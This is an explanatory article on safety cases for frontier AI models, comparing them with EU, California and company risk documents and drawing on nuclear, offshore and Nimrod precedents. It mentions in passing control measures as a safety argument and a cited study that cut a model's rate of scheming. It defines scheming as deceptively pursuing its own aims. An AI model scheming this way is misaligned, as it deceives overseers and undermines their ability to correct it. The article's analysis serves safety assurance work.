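# Safety cases and safety and security reports for advanced AI

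## What safety cases and safety and security reports are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator would not let them start work without one. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available. Developers of these models also produce other documents about risk. Some exist because of laws and codes of practice, such as the Safety and Security Model Report in the European Union and the transparency report in California. Others, such as system cards, began as the companies' own practice. All of these documents may describe the same tests on the same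 model, so they are easy to confuse.

### The parts of a safety case

Most writing on AI safety cases starts from the definition in a British defence standard, Defence Standard 00-56. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces this definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to show, from evidence, that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. The case covers only that use and setting, so a lorry with a sound safety case for dry roads may have none for ice.

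The Ministry distinguishes the safety case from the Safety Case Report. The safety case is the whole argument and all its evidence. Engineers begin assembling it while the project is still a concept, and may keep its parts in several places. The report is a summary of the case that they produce for a milestone such as user trials or entry into service. Writers on AI tend to merge the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes safety cases as reports.

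A safety case is one kind of assurance case. Other assurance cases cover security, reliability and other properties. Under the ISO/IEC standard *Systems and software engineering*, an assurance case contains a top-level claim about a property of a system, an argument that supports this claim through levels of subordinate claims, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that underlie the argument. The standard requires these parts but sets no requirements for their quality, so an assurance case can conform to it and still argue badly.

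To see how the parts fit together, suppose a parent has built a treehouse and wants to persuade a wary neighbour to let her children play in it.

- Context: a platform two metres up an oak, for at most three children aged six to ten, in dry weather, this summer, with an adult in the garden.
- Top claim: the treehouse is safe enough for that use.
- Sub-claim 1: the platform will not give way.
- Argument for sub-claim 1: three children of that age weigh at most 120 kg, and a platform that carries three times as much for a day without shifting will carry them for a summer.
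- Evidence for sub-claim 1: a test in May with 360 kg of sandbags, and photographs of the bolts afterwards.
- Sub-claim 2: a child who falls will not suffer serious injury (with its own argument and evidence about the railing and the ground below).

The test used sandbags, so an argument is needed to connect its result to children. The neighbour will find the weak spot in that argument, because children jump and the test didn't include jumping. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. If a fourth child climbs up, or the children are still playing there in November, the case no longer applies, even though the evidence is as good as before.

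Buhl and colleagues use slightly different names for the parts (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope) and sketch what each might contain for a frontier model. Under scope, the developer records that anyone with a free account can use the model and that an automated monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The evidence includes reports from the developer's own evaluations and from outside red-teamers, whose job is to attack the system. The sketch also allows for the model's abilities to improve somewhat after release, through further training, better prompting and better supporting software. If they improve more than that, the developer has to prepare a new case.

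They presume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. The argument must also be about outcomes. "We ran the best available tests" describes a process, and "the design follows the standard" describes a product. Neither states that the remaining risk is acceptable, though both may help to support that claim.

### Frameworks, safety cases, reports and system cards

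A Framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which risks the company will look for in all its models, which safeguards each level of capability or risk (risk tier) requires, and who is responsible for the decisions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits the companies that sign it, called Signatories, to write one. The Chapter is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, similarly requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

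The Framework sets out how the company will decide, while a safety case gives the reasons why a particular system is safe enough. The two can share material, and the simplest safety case for a current model might be an argument that it stays below every capability threshold in the Framework. Buhl and colleagues consider this argument incomplete, because the case must also show why a model below those thresholds poses no unacceptable risk.

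A Signatory uses a Model Report to inform the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, about a model and its risks. California's transparency report is for the public. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that all frontier developers must publish one before deploying a frontier model, while the framework duty applies only to the large ones. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. Some companies also publish risk reports, which assess the overall risk from their models and give reasons for the assessment. Of the companies' own publications, a risk report is closest in purpose to a safety case, although it may cover many models and settings.

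| Document | What it conveys | Who writes and approves it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the company will assess and limit severe risk across its models | The company, under its own governance procedures | The AI Office, unredacted; the public, in summary (EU) or with redactions (California) |
| Safety case | Why this system is safe enough in this setting | The developer writes it, a reviewer tests it, and a board or regulator decides on it | The reviewer and the decision-maker |
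| Model Report | A model's description, risks and safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead | The company, under its own governance procedures | The AI Office; the public, in summary where the Code calls for one |
| Transparency report | A summary of the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards | The developer | The public |
| System card | Tests, results and safeguards at release | The developer | The public, including customers and researchers |
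| Risk report | The developer's assessment of overall risk, with reasons | The developer | The public |

The least settled part of the table is who reviews a safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the reviewer may work inside or outside the company, and a regulator may both review the case and make the decision. This description covers both an internal reviewer who reports to the head of product and a regulator with the power to refuse, though the internal reviewer gives much weaker assurance.

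### Documents that prove and documents that disclose

Suppose a model fails a set of laboratory-planning tasks. In a system card, that failure is one result among many. In a safety case, it supports a sub-claim, such as that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer has to explain why failing these tasks implies that the model could not give that help in practice. If the explanation does not hold, the sub-claim is unsupported and the top claim may be too. A Model Report includes the result because Signatories must provide evaluation results.

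A safety case is organized around the claim it has to prove, while a report is organized around the items it has to disclose. Whoever writes a safety case chooses the evidence, and can leave out an awkward result by making an argument that doesn't depend on it. A report can contain every item on the list and still give the reader no idea whether the model is safe. Disclosure lists partly correct for selective argument. Under the European Commission's Chapter, Signatories supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, including evaluations their own reasoning does not rely on.

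The Model Report is mostly a disclosure document, but it also contains an argument. Signatories must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins they allowed for error and change, and must name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This amounts to a top claim, a defence of it and some of its limits. A Signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report containing the justification without delay, which suggests that the drafters gave the justification particular weight. The Chapter does not prescribe the form of the justification, so a Signatory could supply a complete safety case, with evidence for each sub-claim, or several pages of prose.

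California's transparency report is closer to a disclosure document. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists its contents as model capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and mitigation measures. The list does not include an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This was a deliberate choice. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill calls it a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability.

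### Goal-based and prescriptive regulation

Safety cases developed under goal-based regulation, which sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the company to choose the means and show that they are good enough. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the measures, down to which guard to fit on which machine. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes its approach as primarily goal-setting and says this gives companies considerable flexibility over the measures they use.

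The choice affects who has to prove what. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) gives the example of a dispute that followed the Texas City refinery disaster. In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, proposed to fine BP a further $87 million, and one point of dispute was old relief valves. The American Petroleum Institute had published a performance standard for such valves as a "recommended practice". BP answered that a recommendation was not mandatory, and that the existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. OSHA then had to show that some rule unequivocally applied. Hopkins argues that if BP had been under a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, the issue would have been whether it had done everything reasonably practicable, and the legal status of the recommendation would not have helped it.

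A safety case regime adds to that duty a requirement to get the regulator's permission. The UK government says its offshore regulations make those who create the risks responsible for demonstrating that they control them, and that operating an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* gives the general rule that certain kinds of work can start or continue only once the regulator has given its consent, granted a licence or accepted the safety case. The operator therefore has the burden of proof from the beginning, and doesn't get permission if its argument is unconvincing. Safety case regimes still include prescriptive rules. Hopkins calls the idea that they abandon prescription an American misconception, since operators name technical standards in their safety cases, which regulators can then enforce, and governments can still set fixed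 rules on matters such as which incidents to report.

The EU Code combines the two styles. Signatories define and justify their own risk tiers, which is goal-based, while the contents and deadlines of the Model Report are largely prescribed. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, so they both make the argument and judge it. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the European Commission's Chapter does not require the Office to accept it before release. A Signatory with a poor justification can therefore release the model and face questions afterwards, whereas an offshore operator with a poor safety case cannot start work.

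### How safety cases came to AI

By early 2024 there were many calls for AI developers to show that their systems were safe, but few accounts of what this would involve. In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues criticized existing proposals as nebulous, including a California bill that would have required a "positive safety determination". They proposed safety cases to fill this gap, and defined the term more narrowly than the Ministry of Defence does. In their definition, a developer argues that the probability of its systems causing a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

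Clymer and colleagues expected safety to become harder to show as models improved. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it could cause one but reliably will not. For very powerful systems, people might have to rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. The paper expected developers to move through these arguments roughly in that order. Test results provide most of the evidence while models fail tests for dangerous capabilities, but once models start to pass, someone has to explain why the system is still safe.

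The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) reasoned in the same way when it set up a research programme on safety cases in 2024. AISI held that capability tests were enough to rule out risks such as an irreversible loss of human control for the models of the time, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Developers were also taking different approaches to safety in a fast-moving field, which favoured a method that each could adapt to its own system. Anthropic had already included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policies for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case, checked by a red team, one of its levels of protection for deployment.

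In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues tied safety cases to the frameworks that companies were then writing. Sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework before the AI Action Summit of 2025, and four had done so. These frameworks can contain commitments that nobody can confirm with a simple check, such as a promise that safeguards will be sufficient. A developer can use a safety case to argue that they are. The AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues later made much the same proposal in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, but conceded that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They did not know, for example, how to specify the top claim or how to quantify confidence in an argument.

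Specialists in safety engineering have since objected that AI safety cases leave out much of the traditional method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that advocates can justify AI safety cases by the method's record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power only if they also adopt the practices behind that record. An aircraft maker bases its case on engineering decisions, made throughout development, that reduce the chance of harm, rather than on test flights that ended without a crash. Much of the AI work argues from tests on a finished model shortly before release. Their account of traditional practice matches the Ministry of Defence's guidance, under which a safety case starts at the concept stage and develops with the design. It is less clear how much of that practice AI developers could copy today, since AISI itself says that every approach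 to making very capable systems safe still depends on open scientific or engineering questions. Developers could at least record, from the start of training, which choices they made for safety and why.

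## How nuclear, offshore and defence regulators have used safety cases

British regulators adopted safety cases one industry at a time, mostly after a disaster. Nuclear sites came first, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Chemical sites followed in 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. Offshore oil came next, in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire, and military aircraft followed in 2002.

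*Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes what the civil regimes have in common. The operator writes the case with help from the workforce, and must show that it has found all the relevant risks and made them as low as reasonably practicable. This legal test weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. An independent regulator with the power to stop the work then examines the case. The regimes differ mainly in this last step.

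| | Nuclear site | Offshore installation | Chemical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The licence holder | The operator or owner | The site operator |
| What it must show | The licence holder has analysed all significant faults and hazards, and the risks are within legal limits and as low as reasonably practicable | The operator has found every hazard that could cause a major accident, has reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and has an adequate safety management system | The operator has assessed its major-accident risks and taken all reasonably practicable steps against them |
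| Who judges it | The Office for Nuclear Regulation, stage by stage | HSE, which must formally accept it | HSE, which examines it and discusses its findings with the operator |
| If it falls short | The regulator can hold a project at its current stage, or take enforcement action against a running plant | The installation may not operate | HSE may prohibit the activity |

### Nuclear sites

Running a nuclear installation in Britain requires a licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants under an Act of 1965. The licence conditions require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and proper arrangements for writing and reviewing it. *Safety cases* (2026), ONR's guide for its inspectors, describes how the case develops at each stage of a plant's life. At the early design stage it is mostly a statement of principles and intentions. Before construction,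 the licensee has to show that the detailed design meets its safety objectives, because a bad layout is hard to correct once built. Before operation, it has to show that the plant as built works safely, often first without radioactive material and then with it. ONR can set a hold point between stages, which stops the project from proceeding until the case is adequate.

Engineers preparing a nuclear safety case list the significant plant faults and the hazards inside and outside the site, estimate how likely and how severe each is, and work out which safety functions have to hold. They might claim, for example, that the fuel will contain its fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults, and support that claim with calculations, experiments or operating experience. The analysis also produces instructions, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules and training requirements,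 so the people running the plant have a reason to consult the case after the regulator has reviewed it.

Licensees normally review the whole safety case every ten years. Refusing to let a running reactor continue operating is complicated because the hazard remains after shutdown. If the licensee cannot justify operation until the next review, ONR expects an adequate case for the meantime and a plan for safe shutdown. If the review uncovers a major shortfall, the licensee must act at once, without waiting for the review to finish.

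ONR issued the current guide in June 2026, replacing two earlier ones, after a government taskforce called for a fundamental reset of how the industry develops safety cases. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR says it wants safety cases to become practical documents again, rather than papers written mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. Regulators had helped cause the problem. Wilkinson recalls that HSE at first pressed for great detail because its inspectors found general statements hard to judge and harder to enforce. Some older nuclear installations ended up with safety cases of several thousand documents.

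### Offshore installations after Piper Alpha

The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988 killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. The main ones were to create a single offshore regulator, which became a division of HSE, and to require a safety case for every installation. Barrell (1992), the new division's chief executive, explains the reasoning in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The case had to cover all the activities on an installation together, because inspectors who look at one piece of hardware at a time can miss how the hazards interact. It also had to cover escape and temporary refuge, because a fire can spread quickly and the crew have nowhere else to go.

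Barrell had to defend the requirement that HSE formally accept each case, which went further than the rules for chemical sites. He argued that the law now required operators to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and that it would be inconsistent for an authority to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* and the regulations that replaced them in 2015 keep this feature, and under both a "current" safety case is one that the regulator has accepted. Once a case is accepted, the operator commits an offence if it doesn't run the installation as the case describes.

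Quantitative risk assessments, which multiply estimated failure rates along chains of events, could still mislead both sides. Wilkinson describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters. The operator's assessment indicated that no changes were worth making. Engineers disagreed, and the operator strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted an automatic system to release the pressure.

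### The Seveso safety report

Chemical companies had to send safety reports to the authorities for years before they had to demonstrate much in them. In 1984, the CIMAH regulations brought the European directive that followed the Seveso accident into British law. Manufacturers had to report their dangerous substances, their installation and management system, the major accidents that could happen, and their measures against those accidents. For the first time, companies had to assess their own hazards. But Barrell observed in 1992 that CIMAH reports "are merely required to give certain information", whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate safety. In principle, a chemical company could therefore comply by accurately describing a dangerous plant.

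The successor regulations, COMAH, closed that gap. Wilkinson counts the COMAH report as a kind of safety case and says demonstration is the main requirement of every such regime. He also reports emerging evidence that some operators, while preparing their reports and before HSE had examined them, found that they could keep smaller stocks of hazardous substances.

The COMAH report is probably the closest precedent for the EU's Model Report, which also combines a disclosure list with a justification. The chemical industry's experience suggests regulators should read the justification first, because a CIMAH report could be complete without one.

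### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's independent inquiry. Its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the fire to fuel that had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe, the cross-feed duct, in a bay low in the fuselage. The crew could not get to the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. Design changes in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had put the fuel system and the hot ducts close together.

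The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. According to Haddon-Cave's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Almost everyone involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years.

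BAE Systems listed the fatal hazard, as H73, but failed to assess it properly. When it handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's managers deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished. The project team had given the task to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

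Nobody consulted the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, who might have objected. Few at their base, RAF Kinloss, knew that the safety case existed. ONR, which reprints the Review's criticisms for its own inspectors, adds that the safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. BAE responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (*BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). Even if the physical cause is uncertain, it is clear that reports went unread and hazards were left unclassified.

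Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each aircraft type would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by one risk register, and an independent airworthiness authority would oversee the system. He also wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case", to remind its writers that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. It still uses the old name.

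Haddon-Cave's speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) describes the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced, but according to his own Review, the Ministry's team called hazard H73 tolerable. Writing the case in-house would have helped only if someone at the Ministry had understood the aircraft and been willing to question its safety.

### Do safety cases work?

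Lord Cullen had found faults similar to those in the Nimrod case when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Railway operators produced safety cases to comply with the regulations and relied on consultants to write them. Auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave, who quotes these findings, blames the way safety cases were misused and still calls them "invaluable".

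Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the safety case method itself. In a 2011 critique, she argued that it invites confirmation bias because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to other evidence. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues place her among several critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance, since adequate ones are very hard to write and review.

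Supporters of safety cases largely accept that the bias exists, and propose to change what the author has to argue. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York whose views Haddon-Cave endorsed, wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where controls still fell short. Kelly also wanted each case to have a critic as skilled as its author. ONR similarly expects licensees to identify weaknesses in their own designs. These remedies are sensible, but the Nimrod programme had hired an independent adviser to question the safety case, and the adviser did not read the reports. So Leveson's objection seems hard to answer with better instructions to authors. A lot depends on whether the reviewer is competent, has no stake in approval, and reads the case.

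The research on effectiveness is thin, and most of it measures something other than accidents:

- Aberdeen University studied the costs and benefits of the offshore regulations for HSE in 1995. Wilkinson quotes its conclusion that they had raised awareness of risk, improved safety management and directed spending better. A follow-up in 1999 was also positive overall. Both studies came within a few years of the regulations, too early to detect a change in rare disasters.
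- Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries in 2016, to see what healthcare could learn. A review of this kind can show how companies use safety cases. It has no comparison group without them, so it cannot show how many accidents they prevent.
- Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill drew on published work and interviews with practitioners for a NASA report of 2017. Buhl and colleagues cite it for the finding that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. People who make a living from a method are not the best judges of it, though they would probably notice if it were useless.

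Even good accident records would not show whether safety cases had made platforms safer. According to Barrell, the government was raising the new regulator's budget from £13 million to a planned £35 million while the offshore industry was adopting safety cases. If platforms became safer, the extra inspectors may be much of the reason. Wilkinson similarly doubts that an older and more prescriptive set of rules, for factory power presses, would have worked so well without active inspectors.

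The most concrete evidence that safety cases help is a handful of repairs. While preparing its safety case, one offshore operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. As the regulations approached, another moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. Wilkinson concludes that preparing the case brings more benefit than the finished document. His examples support this, although as a regulator he is likely to remember the successes. They also suggest why the Nimrod case failed so badly, since the people who prepared it did not expect to find anything.

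### What AI lacks

A frontier AI developer can copy the format of these safety cases more easily than the conditions around them. AI has no licensing authority, and creating one would take experienced staff as well as a law. Barrell's offshore division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by 1994. Its inspectors could also draw on years of experience with chemical plants. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the things AI regulators and developers have yet to build.

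The older industries also know a good deal about how their systems fail. Pipes corrode, valves stick, and fuel burns when it touches something hot, so an engineer can work out what happens when each part of a plant fails. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was already on a list. Nobody has a comparable list for a large AI model, which developers train rather than assemble from parts with known faults.

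AI also lacks adequate accident statistics. Offshore engineers had plenty of data on ordinary valves, but Wilkinson doubted that it applied to the very large, individually made shutdown valves on platforms. Successive AI models may differ from each other much more than two kinds of valve do. Developers can learn from past AI incidents, but a record of them does not give a failure rate for a new model with different abilities.

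New reactor designs have a milder form of this problem. *The Regulatory Challenges Of Licensing Innovation In The UK Nuclear Industry* (Boydon, Hewish and Lawler, 2022) describes a small modular reactor for which ONR found no relevant operating experience or test data. The paper calls the designer's position a Catch-22, presumably because a reactor gains operating experience only by operating. ONR cannot accept a lower standard of safety for a novel design, so the designer has to find another way to make the safety case. An AI developer, by contrast, can release its model and gain operating experience from its customers' use of it.

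## Setting the claim and the acceptable risk

Laws and regulators determine what the operator of a reactor or an oil platform must show in its safety case, but an AI developer usually has to choose its own top claim. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice as well as the argument for it. This is sensible because almost any model can pass if its developer makes a weak enough claim.

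### A claim that a reviewer can test

"Our model is safe to release" is a poor top claim because nobody can say what would show it to be false. An invented developer might write this instead:

> For twelve months after release, use of version 3.2 through our website and API, with web search and code execution on and the listed safeguards running, will add less than 1 in 40,000 to the probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more.

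No practical test could directly measure a probability this small. But a reviewer can now list facts that would count against the claim, and can tell when the developer has changed something the claim depends on.

The claim includes the version number because further training can change what a model can do. Companies that build products on another company's model have less control over the version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may update the model without notice, so customers may be using a version that the builder never tested. The claim also includes the tools because a model that can browse the web and run code can do more than the same model confined to a chat window.

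The claim also covers only the decision to release the model through a website and an API. A developer deciding whether to start a training run has no finished model to test, so it has to argue from predictions. If the model is for internal use, the only users are the developer's own staff, but the model may be able to reach the company's code and computers. Releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is the hardest decision to defend, because anyone can then run a copy without the developer's monitoring. The developer also cannot take the copies back, so limiting the claim to twelve months means very little.

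Even for the website and API, the claim doesn't specify whether the attack must happen within the twelve months. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a year may suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but warn that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. The developer should therefore count any attack that a year's use of the model makes possible, whenever the attack happens.

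Someone also has to choose which harms the claim covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk limit might count harm by malicious users but leave out harm to workers whom AI displaces. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides. A developer can reasonably write a case about large attacks alone, but that case doesn't justify calling the model "safe" in general.

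Deciding how much a safety case should cover is also difficult. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for anything, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications. Developers would rather have one broad case because it lets them sell the model for more uses.

### From hazards to risk scenarios

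A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A model that does well on a virology test may be a hazard. To estimate the risk, the developer has to describe who might misuse the model, what they would do at each step, and how many people might die. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this risk modelling and treats capability scores as one input. It finds that published AI scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

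Koessler and colleagues give an example of such a chain for a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of managing each step. Multiplying the five chances gives an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. But anyone who has managed the first four steps is probably skilled and might have a 1 in 2 chance at the fifth, which would raise the overall chance to 1 in 20,000. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook this dependence between steps.

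Developers also need a way to find hazards in the first place. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the companies' published frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. He proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method whose handbook Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote. It has four stages, which the invented developer might work through like this:

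1. Name the losses to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is mass deaths, and the hazard is that a stranger gets help with a weapon.
2. Map who or what controls the system, and the commands they can give. An automated monitor alerts the staff, who can suspend an account.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. A suspension might come after the user already has the answer.
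4. Work out how that could happen. Perhaps the alerts pile up over a weekend when nobody is reading them.

Even if the monitor passed every test, the weekend problem would remain. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They judged that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the engineers made that judgement in hindsight, and the pilot concerned reliability rather than AI.

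A safety case can fail because it omits a hazard, even if all its evidence is sound. Suppose a developer lists every way a customer might misuse the model and shows that its safeguards deal with each one, but overlooks that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without safeguards. The test results are correct, but they don't support the top claim, because the argument depends on an unstated sub-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that the list contains every significant risk. Even with such a method, analysts can only examine the system as they have described it, and their description might omit the possibility of theft.

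HSE asks companies to consider hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, including outside events whose consequences they can reduce. It does not expect a complete list of hazards. Theft of a model's weights is clearly a foreseeable hazard, but the rule gives less guidance on abilities that nobody has yet seen in a model.

Some risk will remain after the developer has dealt with the hazards it found, and in safety engineering a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming (deceptively pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. To judge whether under 1% is good enough, the risk owner also needs to know what the model could do when it schemes, and needs a standard that the company should have set beforehand.

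### Ways of defining "safe enough"

| Standard | What the developer has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | The chance of a stated harm is below a fixed number | Estimates for AI are unreliable |
| Capability threshold | The model cannot do a stated dangerous task | Ability is only one of the causes of harm |
| Added risk | The model raises the chance of harm by less than a stated amount | People disagree about the baseline |
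| Similarity | The model is close enough to one already accepted | The earlier model may never have had a good case |
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth | The test alone sets no upper limit |

Developers can combine these standards. The invented claim above, for example, puts a probability limit on added risk. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on capability thresholds and later ones to move towards direct measures of risk.

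Added risk seems the natural standard for harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Added risk also depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or a world with every model now on sale. If developers use the second baseline, each can excuse a reckless release by pointing to its competitors' models. A developer can also excuse a release by comparing it only with its own previous model. If each of ten releases adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, the total rises by 1 in 10,000, although no single release looks serious. Using a fixed baseline date would prevent this.

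A claim of similarity has the same weakness, since a series of small differences can add up to a large one. The EU Code has its own rules for comparing a model with an earlier reference model. Safety cases for self-driving cars have a better baseline, because they often aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and accidents involving human drivers have been recorded for a long time.

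ALARP is useful because it requires a company to keep looking for improvements even after it meets a limit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that it could also help with extreme AI risks, where even a negligible chance of human extinction might seem infinitely bad. It is hard to see how, because if a harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability justifies any cost. No precaution could then cost grossly more than it is worth, so the developer could never stop adding precautions. ALARP needs a finite value for the harm and, if it is to rule anything out, an upper limit on risk as well.

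### The Health and Safety Executive's figures

British regulators combine ALARP with fixed limits. The usual source is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which dates from 2001 and which HSE still publishes as the approach its inspectors use. Its figures for a person's risk of death are:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, the risk is unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups.
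- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, it is unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.
- Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable for both.
- In between, people may tolerate it for the sake of the benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site, and regards the risk as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of the plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

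HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE also warns that the large-accident figure may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. An AI model used worldwide differs from a chemical plant at least as much as a dam or a stadium does.

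Developers who borrow these numbers could easily pick the wrong ones. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers already do. They stress that individual risk takes no account of how many people die together. If an event that would kill 6 million people in a country of 60 million is expected once in 100,000 years, each person's risk is 1 in a million a year. That is at the edge of "broadly acceptable", yet hardly anyone would accept that chance of 6 million deaths from a single product.

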